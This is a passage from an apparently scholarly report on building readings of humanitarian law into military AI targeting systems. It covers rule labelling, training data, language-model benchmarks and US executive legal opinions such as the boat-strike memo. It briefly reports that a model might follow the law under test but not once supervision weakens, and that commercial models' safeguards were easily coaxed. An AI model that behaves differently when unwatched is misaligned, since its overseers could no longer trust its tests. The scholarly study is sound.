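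Each encoded rule should therefore carry a label that names its source and who may waive it. The Sanremo handbook already does part of this, since its format for a retained rule names the level of command that must approve its use. The labels for an attack on the terminal might look like this:

| Encoded rule | Source | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Humanitarian law | Nobody |
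| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Humanitarian law | Nobody |
| Do not attack oil export facilities | Government policy | Defence minister |
| Seek approval if more than ten civilians may die | Government policy | Theatre commander |
| Leave the jetty intact until the landing on Friday | Operational need | Commander of the operation |

If the defence minister, who outranks the theatre commander, lifted both policy limits the night before the attack, the system would stop enforcing them but would still protect the jetty. The planner would still have to judge whether the deaths of the twelve night workers would be excessive.

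In the variant, where the army receives no oil, the system would still require a military objective, but the planner could not learn from the label "humanitarian law" whether export revenue is enough to make the terminal one. The label should also name the reading, for example "Article 52, as the US manual interprets it". Otherwise the planner could mistake his own government's position for settled law.

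Soldiers under fire have little use for this information, and Cole and colleagues want the rules themselves to be succinct. The labels are for planners, lawyers and the people who update the system. In an autonomous weapon, the labels could determine which settings a commander may change before launch.

### When the label is in dispute

Whether some rules should be labelled law or policy depends on the state. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so it could treat many of its limits on them as policy. Human Rights Watch reports that the Department of Defense has rolled those limits back. The United Kingdom joined the treaty, so the ban is law for British forces. Finland left in January 2026, after the required six months' notice. A supplier that sold one system to all three countries would need three sets of labels.

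Whether other rules are law or policy is disputed within a single state. Obama's guidance treated the preference for capture as policy, but Israel's Supreme Court had already imposed a similar duty as law. Melzer argued that humanitarian law contains a narrower limit of this kind, and Parks disagreed. The requirement of an imminent threat is also hard to classify, because human rights law sets a similar limit outside armed conflict. A president who waived the requirement as policy could therefore be authorising an unlawful killing.

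The dispute over the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme makes national law another possible source of rules. Rose and Allam report that Hegseth cut the programme against senior officers' advice. Rose (2026) reports in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that lawmakers warned the administration might be violating the law. Congress had written one part of the programme, a centre for civilian protection, into a statute that only Congress can repeal.

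The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify targets may be relevant to the rest of the programme. Critics can argue that if an army recently had teams mapping where civilians were, this was plainly feasible. The department can answer that the law does not require any particular staff, and that "feasible" means what a commander can do with the resources available. The critics' argument is stronger when the teams still exist and a commander chooses not to use them.

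Engineers cannot always resolve these disputes by consulting a manual. Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*, considers whether such manuals state the law or recommend good practice, and a single manual may do both. A disputed label should record the state's position and the main competing one, so that a planner knows when he is relying on his government's claim that a limit is only policy. The power to assign labels should also be separate from the power to waive rules, because a minister who held both could relabel a legal limit as policy and then lift it.

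## How a reading of the law gets built into an AI system

A written rule is easy to label with the interpretation it follows, such as "Article 52, as the US manual interprets it". But much of a military AI system's behaviour comes from training examples and numerical settings, which can reflect a reading of the law that nobody wrote down or consciously chose.

Suppliers make many of the relevant choices. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, list among these the training data, the level of autonomy, the testing and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. They report that references to humanitarian law are largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. That is weak evidence of what the companies know, since a firm can employ former military lawyers without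 advertising it. Their main point, which does not depend on this evidence, is that the state needs people who can check a supplier's claims because the legal duty rests with the state.

### Constraints written as code

In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which Bruun and Goussac cite as an example of translating legal texts into code. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal against stored constraints before the weapon can fire. If the attack would break even one prohibition, such as a ban on damaging cultural property, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, the robot may fire only if an obligation, such as a mission order to destroy enemy tanks, requires it.

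Lawyers and engineers build a reading of the law into the system when they write its constraints. The system can't apply a ban on attacking civilian objects until they specify which facts make an object civilian, and to do that they must decide whether the export revenue an object earns affects its status. Anyone with access to the code can later read what they decided. Arkin's design also recorded whether each constraint came from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement.

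This method works well for some areas of law. The law professor Ashley Deeks, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), gives the example of TurboTax, a program that reliably works out what an American owes in tax. Tax law is full of numbers, and a tax authority and courts can settle what its terms mean. Targeting law has few numbers and no such authority, and Deeks says programmers have found it very hard to translate abstract, context-dependent legal concepts directly into code.

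### Written tests joined to learned perception

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system that combines explicit legal tests with machine learning. It works in four steps:

1. Software extracts the possible attacks from intelligence and predicts the results of each, with probabilities.
2. A trained model scores each result for military advantage and for harm to civilians.
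3. Written tests remove any attack that breaks a weapons treaty, misses the commander's goals or fails a legal rule such as proportionality.
4. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

The proportionality test treats an attack as legal if IH / MA ≤ p, where IH is the expected incidental harm, MA is the expected military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio between them. The threshold p has the same function as the exchange rate k in H > k × A, so whoever sets up the system has to choose its value. That choice is at least easy to find afterwards, because p is a single number in a written test.

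The scores are harder to trace. Human annotators would score possible results, and a model would learn to predict the scores they would give to new ones. Suppose an attack on an oil terminal has a harm score of 4, in a system where p is 1. If the annotators thought lost export revenue mattered little, the model might score the advantage at 2. The ratio is then 2, and the attack counts as illegal. If they thought it mattered a great deal, the model might score the advantage at 8, and the same formula and threshold would then give a ratio of 0.5 and a legal attack.

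Even a written test can contain a disputed interpretation. Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. Kwik and colleagues turn this into a rule that selects the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage. An attack with a harm of 10 and an advantage of 100 would therefore rank above one with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, although it does five times as much harm. They reason that a commander need not take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. Another lawyer could answer that the commander must choose the less harmful attack if it achieves what he needs.

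They accept less transparency in the learned parts because the law already leaves judgements of advantage and harm largely to the commander. That is reasonable when the task is recognising a tank. It is less reasonable for war-sustaining objects, because none of the written tests checks whether an object is a military objective. The software that extracts the possible attacks would have to determine that. An investigator could confirm that an attack on the terminal passed the proportionality test without learning why the system had proposed the terminal.

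### Lists and numerical settings

Armed forces already keep lists of objects they must not strike, such as hospitals, and software can check a proposed target against them. There are also lists of permitted target types, and a staff officer who adds "oil export facilities" to one may have adopted the American reading. A log can show who added the entry and when, but unless the officer also recorded the reasons, nobody can tell whether the officer listed the facilities because they supply the army with fuel or because they earn revenue for the state.

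Legal choices are even harder to notice in numerical settings, because the settings look technical. An engineer may choose the probability at which a program proposes a target to give analysts a manageable number of alerts, without realising that this also decides how much doubt about whether someone is a civilian will stop the program from proposing them. If the supplier ships the software with a default value, the armed force may never discuss the question.

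Such defaults have more influence when people have little time to disagree with them. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

### Training on past decisions

In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Deeks (2020) proposes three phases for building software that predicts facts relevant to a legal decision and leaves the decision to people. Her main example is detention. In some circumstances, an army may detain a civilian who poses an "imperative threat to security", and software could help the army predict which civilians pose one.

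In the first phase, lawyers and programmers identify the law that governs the operation and the facts that matter most under it. For detention, these facts might include a person's age, known hostile acts, past detentions, past employment, tribal relationships, communications and links to armed groups. Choosing the facts is a legal choice. Counting tribal relationships treats a person's family and community as evidence of the threat he poses. Counting past detentions makes someone whom soldiers once detained by mistake look more dangerous the next time. Others can later see both choices if the team keeps its list of facts and its reasons for including them.

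In the second phase, programmers work with lawyers and military operators to build those facts into the software and train it on past cases. Deeks suggests giving the software a narrow task and showing users only its high-confidence predictions.

In the third phase, a military lawyer applies the law to the software's output. For example, if the software predicts with 85% confidence that a man poses a threat, the lawyer decides whether the man meets the legal test for detention and advises the commander.

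In the second phase, a reading of the law can enter the system unnoticed. Software trained on past decisions learns which facts went with approval, but not the legal argument behind it. During the campaign against Islamic State, American lawyers classified tanker trucks as military objectives because the oil trade funded the group's fighting. A program trained on those files would learn to propose tanker trucks near oilfields as targets. A state that rejects the revenue argument in its own manual could buy the program and apply the argument anyway.

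Old files also preserve readings of the law that a state has since abandoned. Until 31 July 2023, the American *Law of War Manual* rejected a presumption of civilian status. A program trained on American targeting records from before that date could keep the older approach to doubt about civilian status long after the manual changed.

Policy can also get built into the software. In Afghanistan, McChrystal's 2009 directive stopped many lawful strikes on houses. If the records show only that commanders refused these strikes, the software will learn the restriction but not that it was temporary policy.

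Showing only high-confidence predictions does not solve this. High confidence can mean only that the people who made the past decisions agreed with one another. Lawyers who all trained on the same manual might classify every export terminal the same way, and the software would then make high-confidence predictions on a question on which states disagree.

The lawyer in the third phase can catch some of these errors by rejecting a proposed target, but he has no reason to look for a person or object that the software left out. It would help more if each file stated whether the lawyer had relied on the army's fuel or the state's revenue, because engineers could then remove the revenue cases and retrain the software.

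Deeks expects that building such software will push officials to agree in advance on which law applies and which facts matter, and may bring in officials from outside the Defense Department. She also expects it to make past decisions easier to audit. Auditors could recover the facts and the confidence level behind a prediction, but they could recover the reading of the law only if someone had recorded it.

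### How people steer language models

A language model has usually been trained on several accounts of humanitarian law before any armed force uses it, likely including treaties, manuals, news reports and scholarly arguments. Developers then adjust it with feedback from people who rate its answers, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that this feedback varies with the raters' backgrounds. A former artillery officer and a former aid worker might prefer different answers about bombing a power station. The resulting model may lean towards a mixture of the raters' views that no government has adopted, and nobody can inspect the model to find a written statement of that mixture.

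Written principles are easier to inspect. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) describes "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a written set of principles, and developers then train it on the improved versions. The developer writes the principles and can publish them. But a principle requiring the model to respect humanitarian law does not settle whether tax revenue makes an oil terminal a target, so the model's answer still depends on the rest of its training.

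The supplier or the armed force can also give the model standing instructions, which it receives with every request. These are easy to read, store and compare, and they can state which reading of the law to apply. Their effect varies by model. When Mavi and colleagues added an instruction that listed acts prohibited by humanitarian and human rights law, the share of unlawful requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation rose from about 25% to 98%. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the share rose only from about 8% to 32%.

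Another option is to give the model a military manual as reference. Software searches the manual for passages relevant to the officer's question and sends them to the model. Someone has to choose the manual and the edition, and the search software determines which passages the model receives. A search of the American manual for "oil exports" might return the section that allows attacks on war-sustaining objects, but it would not return O'Connor's speech on the limits, because the speech is a separate document. A log of the passages would let a lawyer check what the model had received, but not how much weight it gave them.

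None of these methods binds a model as firmly as a constraint binds Arkin's robot. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) makes this objection to a proposal for AI agents that would refuse illegal instructions from the people they serve. Trained models are not code in the usual sense, and nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. A model may also follow the law during tests but stop doing so once supervision weakens.

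Hernandez Delgado also argues that a model that follows only the letter of the law may defeat its purpose, but that following the spirit takes the kind of moral judgement that a turn to law was supposed to avoid. For the oil terminal, even the spirit is in dispute, since one lawyer could say that Article 52 exists to keep the civilian economy out of the war, and another that it exists to let an army attack whatever keeps the enemy fighting.

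### What tests of language models measure

Mavi and colleagues tested whether models refuse plainly unlawful requests. They wrote 322 prompts based on the Red Cross's 161 customary rules and gave them to eight models. One prompt was about whether an army could flog prisoners in public to deter others. Three language models classified each answer as a refusal or not by majority vote. Refusal rates ranged from 89% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

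The researchers deliberately chose unambiguous violations, so the results show whether a model recognises a war crime, not which reading of the law it applies to a disputed case such as a refinery. An explained refusal can also be legally inaccurate. The paper's own example of a good one cites Article 35 of Additional Protocol I against the use of incendiary weapons on civilians, but Article 35 deals with unnecessary suffering and severe environmental damage and does not mention incendiary weapons.

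Drinkall observed what models chose to attack in 90 simulated crises. In each, one model played six fictional states for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per state each turn from a list of 30. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target in about 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about 17%. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

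He also counted attacks on dual-use targets such as bridges, ports and power facilities. The averages per simulation were 17.4 for Llama, 16.8 for GPT-4o and 14.8 for Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drinkall did not classify these attacks as lawful or unlawful, because that would depend on facts the simulation left out. His study therefore shows how often the models chose attacks whose legality is contested, but not which reading of the law they followed.

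Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Li and colleagues tested a later group in January and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions tested, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, complied in 31%, which fell to 7.5% after the researchers compressed it heavily to run on limited hardware. Newer models have superseded this group too, but the effect of compression still matters, because an engineer who shrinks a model to fit a field computer may change how it applies the law without changing its instructions.

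The test includes contested rules, but three military law experts turned each legal principle into a checklist, which fixed one reading in advance. Three of the nine language models under test then applied the checklists. The choice of reading matters most for disproportionate force, which accounted for 38% of the recorded violations, more than any other category.

Refusals in the same test did not correspond closely to the law either. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused those set in post-Soviet Eurasia, which were just as violent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers' filters for sensitive political subjects.

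Johns and colleagues are more open about their choice of authority, since they base each question on one named US document. They count every refusal as a failure, because all their questions have a lawful answer. Some models refused, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violence.

Safeguards in commercial models are also unreliable, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026), which reports research by the evaluation company Vals AI.

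None of these tests measures whether a model follows the reading its user has chosen. A test of that would present the same facts twice, name a different reading each time and check whether the answer changed when it should. Shoker and Dorsey report that humanitarian law is missing even from the standard tests that leading AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. They add that a fixed set of questions reveals little about how officers will use a model under pressure, so a military would also need to test the model together with its users.

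### Two rule sets for the oil terminal

The two main readings of war-sustaining objects can be written as short rule sets that differ in one line. Both sets below leave out some grounds in Article 52, such as an object's location, that do not affect the terminal.

Rule set A follows most expert groups:

1. List what the object provides to the enemy's armed forces, such as weapons, fuel or transport.
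2. Ignore any money the object earns for the enemy.
3. If the list is empty, treat the object as civilian and refuse the task.
4. Ask the planner what definite military advantage the attack offers, and refuse if there is none.
5. Continue to precautions and proportionality.

Rule set B follows the wording of the US manuals:

1. List what the object provides to the enemy's armed forces, such as weapons, fuel or transport.
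2. Add any money the object earns that helps to sustain the enemy's war effort.
3. If the list is empty, treat the object as civilian and refuse the task.
4. Ask the planner what definite military advantage the attack offers, and refuse if there is none.
5. Continue to precautions and proportionality.

In the variant, the terminal exports the tenth of its oil that would otherwise go to the army. It also supplies a city's power station, which has no known military user. The list is therefore empty after rule 1 in both sets. Under set A, the system ignores the export taxes and refuses the task at rule 3.

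Under set B, the planner can add the taxes if they help to pay for the war, and the system moves on to rule 4. The planner might answer that the enemy has no other large source of income and that its army will be unable to pay for ammunition within two months. If he has evidence for this, the system continues to precautions and proportionality, where the night workers' expected deaths count against the attack. If he writes only that the strike will reduce enemy revenue, the result depends on what the designers counted as a sufficient answer. They could use O'Connor's factors and require him to show that the money reaches the army and is hard to replace. Without such a requirement, the system might accept his one sentence.

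A lawyer who compares the two sets of rules will see in seconds that they differ only in rule 2. A program trained on old strike files has no written rules to compare, so the lawyer would have to submit the original terminal, the variant, and a version with neither army fuel nor export taxes, and compare the results. If the program still proposed an attack on the last version, it would be relying on something other than the fuel or the taxes, perhaps only the fact that earlier lawyers had usually approved strikes on oil terminals.

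## Who speaks for the state when the executive changes its reading in wartime

The two rule sets for the oil terminal differ in one line, and engineers building a system that can refuse orders for American forces would want the government to tell them which version to use. Several offices in Washington could answer, and they might disagree. One of them, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, can overrule the others with a single opinion, even during a military campaign.

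### The offices that interpret the law

In *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (Lieber Institute, 2020), Deeks counts at least three departments that interpret humanitarian law for the United States: Defense, State and Justice. White House officials from the National Security Council often join them. The Defense Department's general counsel, a civilian appointee, issues the *Law of War Manual*. The State Department's legal adviser explains the American position to other governments.

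Judge advocates apply the law to particular operations. Since 2004, a federal statute has barred anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with their independent legal advice to commanders, or with the advice that each service's top uniformed lawyer gives its leaders. When President George W. Bush signed the provision, he said he would interpret it consistently with the power of the attorney general and the department's general counsel to issue opinions that bind military lawyers. Under that interpretation, a judge advocate may tell a commander that such an opinion is wrong, but the opinion still governs.

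The Office of Legal Counsel exercises the attorney general's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, and the branch treats the office's advice as binding, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. In February 2025, President Trump reinforced this hierarchy with an executive order that made his and the attorney general's legal views binding on all executive officials. Neither the order nor the office's opinions bind Congress, the courts or other countries.

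An opinion also protects the people who follow it. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* gives two main reasons. Courts may find it unfair to punish someone who reasonably relied on the government's assurance that an act was legal. And a new administration that prosecuted such people would discourage officials from seeking or trusting legal advice. But Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that an opinion does not itself confer immunity, although good-faith reliance on one would be a significant obstacle to prosecution. A foreign or international court would not have to accept the opinion as a defence.

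This protection from prosecution gives an officer with doubts a strong reason to comply. Software cannot be prosecuted, so a legal opinion affects a system that refuses only if someone changes its encoded rules.

### Israel's courts and legal advisers

Israel also gives government lawyers the power to bind the executive, but its Supreme Court is much more willing to review their work. The Military Advocate General, the army's top lawyer, takes professional direction from the attorney general, not the chief of staff. The attorney general's interpretation binds the government unless a court rejects it.

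Israel's Supreme Court hears petitions against military policy, sometimes while fighting continues. In 2006 it rejected part of the government's reading of the law on killing members of armed groups. American judges have mostly avoided such questions. In 2010 a federal court dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen whom the US government was trying to kill in Yemen, partly because it thought the political branches should decide the matter.

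Designers of an Israeli system that can refuse orders could therefore encode some readings that a court has approved, while American designers would mostly depend on the executive's readings. The difference is limited, because Israeli judges often defer to the army on operational questions, and the government's lawyers have come under political pressure too. In August 2025 the cabinet voted to dismiss the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, but the Supreme Court stopped the dismissal from taking effect.

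### The interrogation memoranda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel reinterpreted the law on prisoners. Its January 2002 memorandum, quoted in The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs*, concluded that customary international law "does not bind the President, or restrict the actions of the United States military". The memorandum was about detainees, but its claim would also make many of the targeting rules policy rather than law for a state outside Additional Protocol I.

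The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, objected within days. But in February 2002 President Bush decided that Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards of humane treatment, did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. He ordered forces to treat them humanely, subject to military necessity, but only as a policy that the president could withdraw. The US Supreme Court did not reject his reading of Article 3 until 2006.

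In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel also narrowed the definition of torture, writing that physical pain qualified only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. It added that a criminal ban on torture might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president ordered in wartime. A companion opinion approved the CIA's use of waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

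The military adopted harsher methods by a separate route. On 2 December 2002 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, authorised aggressive interrogation techniques for use at Guantánamo Bay. The Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, protested, and in January 2003 Rumsfeld suspended the harshest techniques and set up a working group to study interrogation. Its members had to treat the Office of Legal Counsel's analysis as authoritative.

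In February and March 2003, senior judge advocates from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps objected in writing. They warned that:

- some of the proposed techniques could violate American criminal law and military law;
- interrogators could face prosecution at home or abroad;
- enemies might treat captured Americans in the same way;
- the methods departed from standards that the armed forces had taught for decades.

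The Office of Legal Counsel issued its formal opinion for the Pentagon on 14 March, and the working group's final report largely followed it. In April Rumsfeld approved 24 of the 35 techniques the group had considered, leaving out the most extreme. The judge advocates had lost the legal argument, but they may have helped to limit which techniques he approved.

The office that had written the opinions withdrew them itself. Jack Goldsmith became its head in October 2003, and in December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the March opinion. He withdrew the August 2002 opinion on torture in June 2004, soon after the press published it. A replacement opinion in December 2004 abandoned the narrow definition of torture, but in 2005 the office approved waterboarding again, this time under the new standard. In January 2009 President Obama ordered officials to stop relying on the office's interrogation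 opinions from the Bush years.

Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, called waterboarding unlawful. He later said the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the office's guidance, as Executive Functions recounts. Courts-martial did convict low-ranking guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. A Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the guards had not simply acted on their own, because senior officials had conveyed through their decisions that physical pressure was acceptable.

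The judge advocates' memoranda could not override the Office of Legal Counsel, but they left a record that the administration had known of the objections. In 2004, after the dispute, Congress protected judge advocates' independence by law, and in 2005 it limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

### The boat strikes and their secret opinion

The reinterpretation behind the boat strikes directly concerns targeting. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, recounts the events. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring forces to identify anyone aboard. The first strike came on 2 September,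 and the Office finalised its opinion three days later.

Those dates suggest that the lawyers justified a decision the president had already made. The government says the lawyers had advised the White House and several agencies weeks before finalising the text. Both can be true, since officials can seek advice early and still make clear which answer they want.

Charles Young, then a senior Defense Department lawyer, told a Senate committee that the opinion came from an interagency group of lawyers. Stein, Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, quote his list of participants: the CIA, the State and Justice departments, the White House counsel, and the Defense Department's general counsel and judge advocates. They also cite a Washington Post report that the group was restricted and reached a unanimous conclusion.

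Unanimity in a restricted group is weak evidence of what lawyers outside it think. The Intercept's sources said that senior government lawyers had questioned the strikes long before they began. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the top judge advocate at Southern Command, which runs the operation, had considered the strikes potentially unlawful and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer with knowledge of the operation had raised such concerns.

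The opinion remains classified, so accounts of it come from people who have read it or heard about it. According to The Intercept, the office reasoned that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the drugs are a military objective because they earn the cartels money. It treated the people aboard as civilians whose deaths count as incidental harm, outweighed by the military advantage of destroying the cargo. The office also invoked the collective self-defence of Latin American countries and concluded that personnel who take part are safe from prosecution.

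An armed conflict with a non-state group requires sustained violence and an organised armed opponent. Ingber told The Intercept she had seen no evidence that the United States had suffered an armed attack or that the alleged smugglers belonged to an organised armed group fighting it. If she is right, humanitarian law does not apply, and neither the status of the cargo nor the proportionality of the deaths can justify a strike.

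Even in a real armed conflict, the argument would depend on the minority American reading of war-sustaining objects, and O'Connor's limits on that reading would make it harder to make. Drug money may be a cartel's main income, but its supporters would have to show that the cartel spends it on fighting the United States and not on running its business. The administration's better precedents are the strikes on Taliban drug laboratories and Islamic State's oil, but in both cases the United States was already fighting an armed enemy.

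The opinion's reported treatment of the crews also conflicts with the office's later memorandum on Maduro, under which assisting in war-sustaining activities counts as direct participation in hostilities. Engineers who encoded the first reading would include a boat's crew in the expected civilian harm, while those who encoded the second could leave the crew out. The same office produced both readings within four months, so "the state's reading" could refer to either.

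Trump has publicly defended the strikes as a way to save lives rather than to cut off a cartel's income, saying that each boat destroyed would otherwise have killed 25,000 Americans with drugs. A Justice Department spokesperson told The Intercept that the strikes complied with the laws of armed conflict, so the orders were lawful and personnel could not be prosecuted for obeying them. Brian Finucane, another former State Department lawyer, called the opinion "legal backfilling" for a decision already made.

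### Obeying an opinion few can read

Representative Jim Himes, who had read the opinion, explained why an officer would probably comply with an order he suspects is illegal. The officer can take the question up the chain of command, but he soon reaches the people who issued the opinion, and they would be judging their own disputed reading.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in April 2026 that he trusted commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion" (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*). Senator Tim Kaine, who had examined the files on roughly the first 46 strikes, replied that there was a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions in the opinion. The files are classified, so outsiders cannot test his claim. If he is right, commanders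 could be applying the opinion in good faith to facts it does not cover.

The government has shown the opinion to members of Congress in a secure room but has not published it. In July 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, told senators that the administration had been transparent because the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had briefed them, according to a court letter from the civil liberties group ACLU (2026). Young had pointed out earlier that the Obama administration also kept the legal basis for its strikes secret for years. Briefings let some legislators question the reasoning, but other lawyers still cannot check it.

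On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer held that the Defense Department had adopted the opinion as its "working law", a term for internal legal positions that an agency applies. That defeated two of the government's grounds for secrecy. He also found that the opinion might still be protected as a confidential communication with the president, and he asked who had seen it. The government asked him to reverse that order, and he refused on 27 October. ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists filings up to 18 November and records no release.

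The strikes have continued, and an attack on 30 November 2026, the 73rd that the military had disclosed, killed six people. The Associated Press puts the total at at least 246 dead, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* reports that the Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, counts 249 dead or presumed dead, including 23 people who survived a strike but were never recovered.

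The Defense Department's general counsel told the court that only certain senior leaders and their lawyers had access to the department's copy of the opinion. Engineers without access could encode the result in software, such as a rule that permits strikes on boats linked to a listed group, but not the conditions the lawyers attached. Nobody testing the system could then tell whether it applied the opinion correctly.

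### Changes to the military's legal offices

In February 2025, more than six months before the first boat strike, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy. He told reporters that the lawyers were not well suited to advising on lawful orders. In a television interview, he said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks".

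A defence secretary may reasonably want lawyers who find lawful ways to carry out a mission, but the law also requires those lawyers to tell a commander when an attack is unlawful, even if that obstructs the mission. The 2004 statute protects the advice of a service's top lawyer but not his job, so the government can replace him without formally interfering with what he says. His successors may conclude that some advice would put their own jobs at risk.

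These dismissals came before the boat strikes, so objections to actual strikes could not have directly caused them. But The Intercept's sources linked the August 2025 dismissal of Rear Admiral Milton Sands, who led the Navy's special forces, to his concerns about the planned attacks. The Pentagon denied the link.

In March 2026 the Pentagon began a review of the military's legal offices. It could remove duplicated work or give judge advocates clearer duties. It could also move decisions from uniformed lawyers, whose independence the statute protects, to civilian lawyers who answer to political appointees. For a refusing system, the important details are who approves its encoded rules and whether a judge advocate who disagrees can still reach the commander.

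### From the field to headquarters

American doctrine tells commanders to delegate decisions wherever possible, and legal work follows a similar pattern. According to the Lieber Institute, lawyers from several agencies usually agree on which body of law applies to a conflict, but they seldom decide which facts matter for a particular target or detainee. Judge advocates in the field make most of those decisions.

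Deeks argues that encoding the law could move much of the legal decision-making to headquarters, because officials would have to settle the relevant facts in advance, and perhaps also how confident a prediction must be to meet the legal standard. Those choices affect foreign policy and alliances, so the State and Justice departments may want a say in them. She notes that difficult legal questions also drew in lawyers from across the government for cyber operations under Obama and the review of detainees at Guantánamo. Even if the Defense Department keeps control, more of its offices may take part.

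She thinks agreement between agencies could give the military more confidence in its software, and that diplomats who had helped shape the rules could explain them to allies. But the military may resist sharing its authority, the agencies may fail to agree, and a number in code may be a poor substitute for a flexible legal standard.

The interrogation memoranda and the boat strikes give reason to doubt that wider participation would produce independent scrutiny. Judge advocates sat on the 2003 working group and, according to Young, took part in the group behind the boat opinion, but the Office of Legal Counsel still had the last word in both cases. Including more agencies would help most if each had to record its position before the office ruled, because later officials could then see what the agencies had warned about.

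Centralisation also changes how quickly a new reading takes effect. Suppose the Office of Legal Counsel decided that export revenue alone could make an oil terminal a military objective, and that the terminal's workers were taking a direct part in hostilities. Today the opinion would pass through several layers of lawyers before it affected an attack. A judge advocate reviewing the variant in which the army receives no oil from the terminal might accept the new rule but point out that the enemy treasury had plenty of other income, so the attack offered no definite advantage. He would be applying the opinion to facts the Office had not considered.

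If headquarters instead sent the new reading to every refusing system overnight, planners in every theatre would stop getting the old refusal, and the count of expected civilian deaths would no longer include the terminal's workers. Without a warning, planners would have little reason to call a lawyer. How easily this could happen would depend on the technical and legal restrictions on such changes.

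The same speed could help correct an error. After Goldsmith withdrew his support for the March 2003 opinion, officials still had to find and change the orders and practices that relied on it. A central record of encoded rules would show which systems used a withdrawn reading, and one update could remove it from all of them. A field lawyer may also fail to stop an error, because he shares his government's view or fears for his career.

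A state can encode its reading of the law and still keep a lawyer in the field. The judge advocate in the third phase of Deeks's proposal could still object if the system showed him when its reading had changed and which office had changed it. That arrangement cannot work in the same way for an autonomous weapon after launch.

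## Who may change the rules once a system is in use

When a system's reading of humanitarian law changes during use, a judge advocate will want to know whether anyone had the authority to change it. That depends partly on how the original rule refers to the law. The rule may use a frozen reference, which fixes the law as it stood on a particular date, or a moving reference, which follows the law as it changes.

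Suppose that in June 2023 engineers had told a refusing system to apply the American *Law of War Manual*. If they had limited the system to that month's text, it would still lack the presumption of civilian status that the Defense Department adopted on 31 July. If they had told it to apply the current version, it would have gained the presumption with the next update, but it would also apply any later amendment that let planners leave the oil terminal's twelve night workers out of the expected deaths.

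If a system's rules are meant to update when their source changes, engineers also have to decide whether that source is the treaty or a defence ministry's manual. The wording of Article 52 of Additional Protocol I has not changed since 1977, while a ministry can edit its manual at any time. An instruction to follow "the law" could refer to either.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints the main clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not direct autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. The agreement also says that AI in such weapons must undergo rigorous testing before deployment, and it cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons,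 Directive 3000.09, by its date of 25 January 2023.

According to OpenAI, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

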